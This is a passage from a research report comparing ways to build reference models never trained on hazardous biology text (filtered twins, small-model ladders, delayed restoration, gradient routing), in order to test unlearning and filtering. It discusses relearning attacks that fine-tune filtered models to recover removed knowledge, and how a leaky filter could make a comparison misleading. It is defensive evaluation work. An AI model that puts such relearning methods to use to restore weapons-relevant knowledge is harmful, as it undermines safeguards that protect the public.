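A smaller pool also contains fewer hazardous documents that the filter missed, though, and the poisoning experiments suggest that their number can matter more than their share of the pool. A developer could check for this by training one small model on all the documents that would pass the filter in the full-size run.

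Predicting large models from small ones is already uncertain, and a mixture of experts adds to the uncertainty. The ladder ranks models by active parameters, but how much a model can memorise probably depends on its total parameters too. The developer would therefore have to keep the ratio of total to active parameters the same on every rung.

### Filtering first and restoring the text later

A developer can train a model on filtered text first, save a checkpoint, and then add the removed text to produce the full version. This gives the developer a checkpoint from before the model saw any text about viruses, which ordinary training does not provide.

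For example, suppose 5% of the training text is hazardous. The developer trains on filtered text for the first 90% of the run and saves a copy of the model. The last 10% is half hazardous text and half ordinary text, which should keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. The run uses the same amount of text as a normal one, so producing the saved copy requires no extra training.

But that copy has had 10% less training than the target. The developer can make up the difference by training the copy further on ordinary text, which adds 10% to the compute and gives both models the same number of training tokens.

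A practical problem is that developers lower the learning rate over the run. With a schedule like Beam's, it would be only about 2.5% of its peak when the last tenth began (calculated from the schedule), and training steps that small might teach the model little of the restored material. The developer would have to either keep the rate high until the two versions separate and then lower it for each, or raise it again for the full version.

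#### How easily a model learns the missing text

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could restore removed content "reasonably" efficiently, while an attacker would still find it quite expensive. They base this on the experiment in which a filter switched on 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective. They seem to reason that if a model can learn most of a subject from a limited period of exposure, a limited period of restoration should also be enough.

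But the experiment tested the opposite of restoration. Its models saw medical text early in training and not late, and none had the text put back. At most, the results make it plausible that restoration would take little compute.

The relearning tests come closer. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one after 85 to 92 million biology tokens. Half of each batch was other text, so relearning took about 170 to 184 million tokens in total, or 5% of the length of pretraining (calculated). That is little extra training for a developer, though the experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and measured only loss.

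The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models had not caught up after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the strong filter had removed roughly 150 times that much text. Nobody has tried putting all of it back, so it is not known whether the model would catch up completely. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject may work less well than including it in pretraining. In protein models, however, restoration worked almost perfectly.

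#### What the different order changes

The saved copy and the full model differ in more than the missing text. The full model saw the hazardous documents late in training, close together and perhaps at a different learning rate. If knowledge learned late is easier to remove, an unlearning method could pass the test on this model but fail on one that learned virology throughout pretraining.

That is less of a problem for the developer's own product. If the developer trained the product in this order, the product learned the hazardous knowledge late in training, and the test is fair for that model. But the result shouldn't serve as general evidence for the unlearning method.

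Both versions could also become products. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one. Each version would then need its own later training, and with a recipe like Beam's this would cost more than all of pretraining.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Gradient routing is meant to produce both versions from one run without changing the order of the data. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject, steers what the model learns about it there, and deletes that part afterwards. Cloud and colleagues proposed the method in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

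A language model consists of a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of hidden units, which process it further. In the Wikipedia experiment, the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every block. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

| Text | What the model uses to predict it | Weights that change |
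|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled ordinary | The network with the reserved weights set to zero | All the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | All weights |

For hazardous text, the software calculates the change (the gradient) for every weight, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Training on ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

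Cloud and colleagues' version blocks the error signal earlier, as it travels back through the network. This also distorts the changes to other weights and lets hazardous text alter some weights the developer keeps. In the Wikipedia experiment, the finished model trained with their version performed only about as well as a weakly filtered one a fifth of the way through training.

#### Why unlabelled text does less harm

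SGTM is attractive because it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject, the model tends to use them for unlabelled text on that subject too, so most of the learning happens there. Shilov and colleagues tested this by measuring how much unlabelled text would change each part of the network. Hazardous text mainly affected the reserved weights, and ordinary text mainly affected the others.

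They did this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In other runs they deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. When 1% was unlabelled, the model after deletion was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. An ordinary filter that missed the same 1% left much more Spanish in the model. The method also made the model's English worse, about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through its training.

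To measure how much gets through, the team defined leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

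Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size it stayed between 0.5% and 2%, even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. This is encouraging, but leakage is a proportion, and the training text grew about eightfold over the same range. The absolute amount that leaked therefore fell only if the proportion fell by more than a factor of eight. A model with 64 million parameters is also far smaller than any that could help someone build a weapon.

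#### The compute penalty

The team reports compute slowdowns for the Wikipedia experiment as percentages. A 95% slowdown is 20-fold, because an unfiltered model would have needed only 5% of the compute.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

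The filtered models did better than the baseline on general subjects because they used the freed-up training for more text on those subjects. SGTM's loss on general subjects was equivalent to losing 5% of the training run (the paper gives 6% elsewhere). It removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring sciences, presumably because it also caught biology in articles under other labels. The team repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forbidden subject and got much the same results.

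A 5% penalty is small compared with a complete second run, but it applies only to the model after deletion. Before deletion, the same model had an 85% penalty on biology, so the "full" version had never learned the subject properly. Such a pair is not much use for testing unlearning, because the full version has little to unlearn.

Shilov and colleagues improved this by reserving more units and allowing biology text to change some shared weights. The full version's penalty on biology fell to 30%, with almost no loss elsewhere. Deleting the reserved units raised the penalty to 88%, equivalent to about an 8-fold slowdown, compared with 20-fold for the weak filter. The developer must therefore trade off how much biology the full version knows against how much deletion removes, and the best settings for achieving both are unknown.

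#### Does the reduced model count as never trained?

By the strict definition, it doesn't. At least with the strictest settings, text labelled as hazardous never directly changes the weights that remain. But it changes the reserved weights, which are used in predicting unlabelled text, and training on that text changes the remaining weights. So the remaining weights end up different from what they would have been without the hazardous text.

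In practice, the reduced model needs to behave like a filtered one, and relearning is the best available test of whether it does. The SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, as many as the strictly filtered model did. Some of that resistance could have come from the SGTM model being slightly worse at everything, so the team also compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when those models were no better than it at general subjects. In this comparison, the SGTM model learned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first, and then at the same rate. The team suspects that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

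So the reduced model is an approximate reference, and a filtered model is needed to check the approximation. GRAM, a related method from Anthropic and AE Studio, has passed that kind of check at up to 5 billion parameters, though only on loss. A developer could train filtered copies of the small rungs to check the method there, and rely on the reduced model at full size. The overhead would be about 1.1% for the copies, plus the routing penalty.

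One advantage over a twin is that the full and reduced versions share a random seed and data order. This avoids the chance differences between separate runs, which can hide a gap of a few points.

Later training could put the subject back into the weights that remain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to reinforcement learning, in models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters. Each model has two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one permanent and one removable. When a detector detects unwanted behaviour, the software blocks the change to the permanent adapter and doubles the change to the removable one, which keeps the overall strength of training the same. The method targets behaviour, so it is unclear whether it would also confine facts about virology to the removable adapter.

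### The designs compared

The compute figures are shares of one pretraining run. They exclude later training and the filter, which takes less than 1% of the operations.

| Design | Extra compute | Size of the reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full filtered twin | 100% | Full | Cost, and use of the main cluster |
| Filtered ladder | 11.1%, or 1.1% without the top rung | About a third of the target's, or a tenth | Needs extrapolation |
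| Filter first, restore later | None, or 10% in the example for equal training | Full | The target learns the subject late |
| SGTM | About 5% | Full, minus the reserved weights | Only approximately never trained |

The filtered ladder is the easiest to adopt, because it does not change the final run. The other cheap designs require a developer to train its most expensive model differently, using a method that nobody has publicly tested at that scale. If restoring the removed text worked at a few billion parameters, filtering first would probably be the best choice, because it gives a full-size reference for at most a small part of the cost of a twin.

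### What developers disclose

Many large developers say they filter their training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of them had described their methods, how much data they removed, or the effect on what the model could do. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. Anthropic has since measured the effect of a weapons filter by comparing matched pairs of models, but these were research models, and it didn't give their size.

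The overview of Beam's 2026 report mentions only in general terms that the team filtered harmful content and personal information from the pretraining data. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. The rating means, in part, that Beam doesn't materially expand these threats compared with similar open-weight models. That comparison is reasonable before a release, but it doesn't measure how much Beam knows because of hazardous text in its own data.

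Informal remarks from people at AI companies fill some of the gap, but they are hard to use. If someone reports that filtering made a model worse at biology, the reader needs to know whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages, how much hazardous knowledge it removed, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks written by experts. Perhaps the team could have avoided the loss by replacing the removed documents with harmless biology, or by fine-tuning on some afterwards. It may not even be clear whether anyone ran the experiment or only extrapolated from a simpler one.

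Developers of biological models have left a similar gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if it had trained on them from the start, so we can't tell how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning undid.

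Here the missing twin is the model trained on unfiltered data, which would be the more dangerous of the two. The developer could keep that model's weights private and publish only its scores.

#### Who has asked for references

Yoon and colleagues come closest to a general demand. They want anyone who claims that a model has unlearned something to name the reference and its source. Rathi and Radford propose making two versions of a model, as do Shilov and colleagues, but both aim to give different users different access, and a matched pair would be a by-product. The UK AI Security Institute helped build the *Deep Ignorance* models, which is a practical contribution rather than a request to developers.

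No safety institute or standards body appears to have asked developers to produce a reference model never trained on hazardous knowledge alongside a commercial model, and no developer appears to have published such a reference.

### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Although cost is a good argument against a full twin, it is a weak one against a filtered ladder. A developer that already tests every data change on a series of small models can hardly call another 1.1% prohibitive. The top rung is harder to justify at 10%, but its result needs the least extrapolation.

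How much the reference delays release depends on when the developer starts training it. A twin of Beam would occupy the same cluster for nearly four more weeks, or need a second cluster. The small filtered models can start training as soon as the recipe is final and finish before the main run ends. An open-weight model has to pass the comparison before release, but for a closed model the comparison could come afterward, because the developer can still change or withdraw the model.

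Confidentiality is the more serious objection. O'Brien and colleagues say companies keep their pretraining secret because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Publishing a reference's weights would give competitors a free model, and publishing its data could give plaintiffs evidence.

A developer can report a lot without doing either. Reflection AI publishes how many web pages it started with (245 billion), how many remained after it removed exact duplicates (97 billion), and how many tokens of each kind of text it trained on. It could publish the same kind of figures for a hazard filter, along with the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on each rung, without revealing any documents.

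The public would still have to trust the figures. Outside evaluators could check them by running the relearning tests on the developer's own machines with their own attack data, and they would take away only the scores. Some evaluators already have access to models before release. Gray Swan and Irregular, for example, both tested Beam.

Evaluators would also have to check the filter, because a filter that misses hazardous text produces a reference that is easier for the developer to match. This can happen without cheating if the developer stops improving the filter once the comparison looks good.

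Reading a sample of the filtered data isn't enough. If an evaluator reads 10,000 random documents and finds nothing hazardous, the true share is probably below 0.03% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a collection of 400 million documents could still contain 120,000 hazardous ones. Searching the whole collection for the evaluator's own list of terms would be a much stronger check, and it can run on ordinary processors inside the company.
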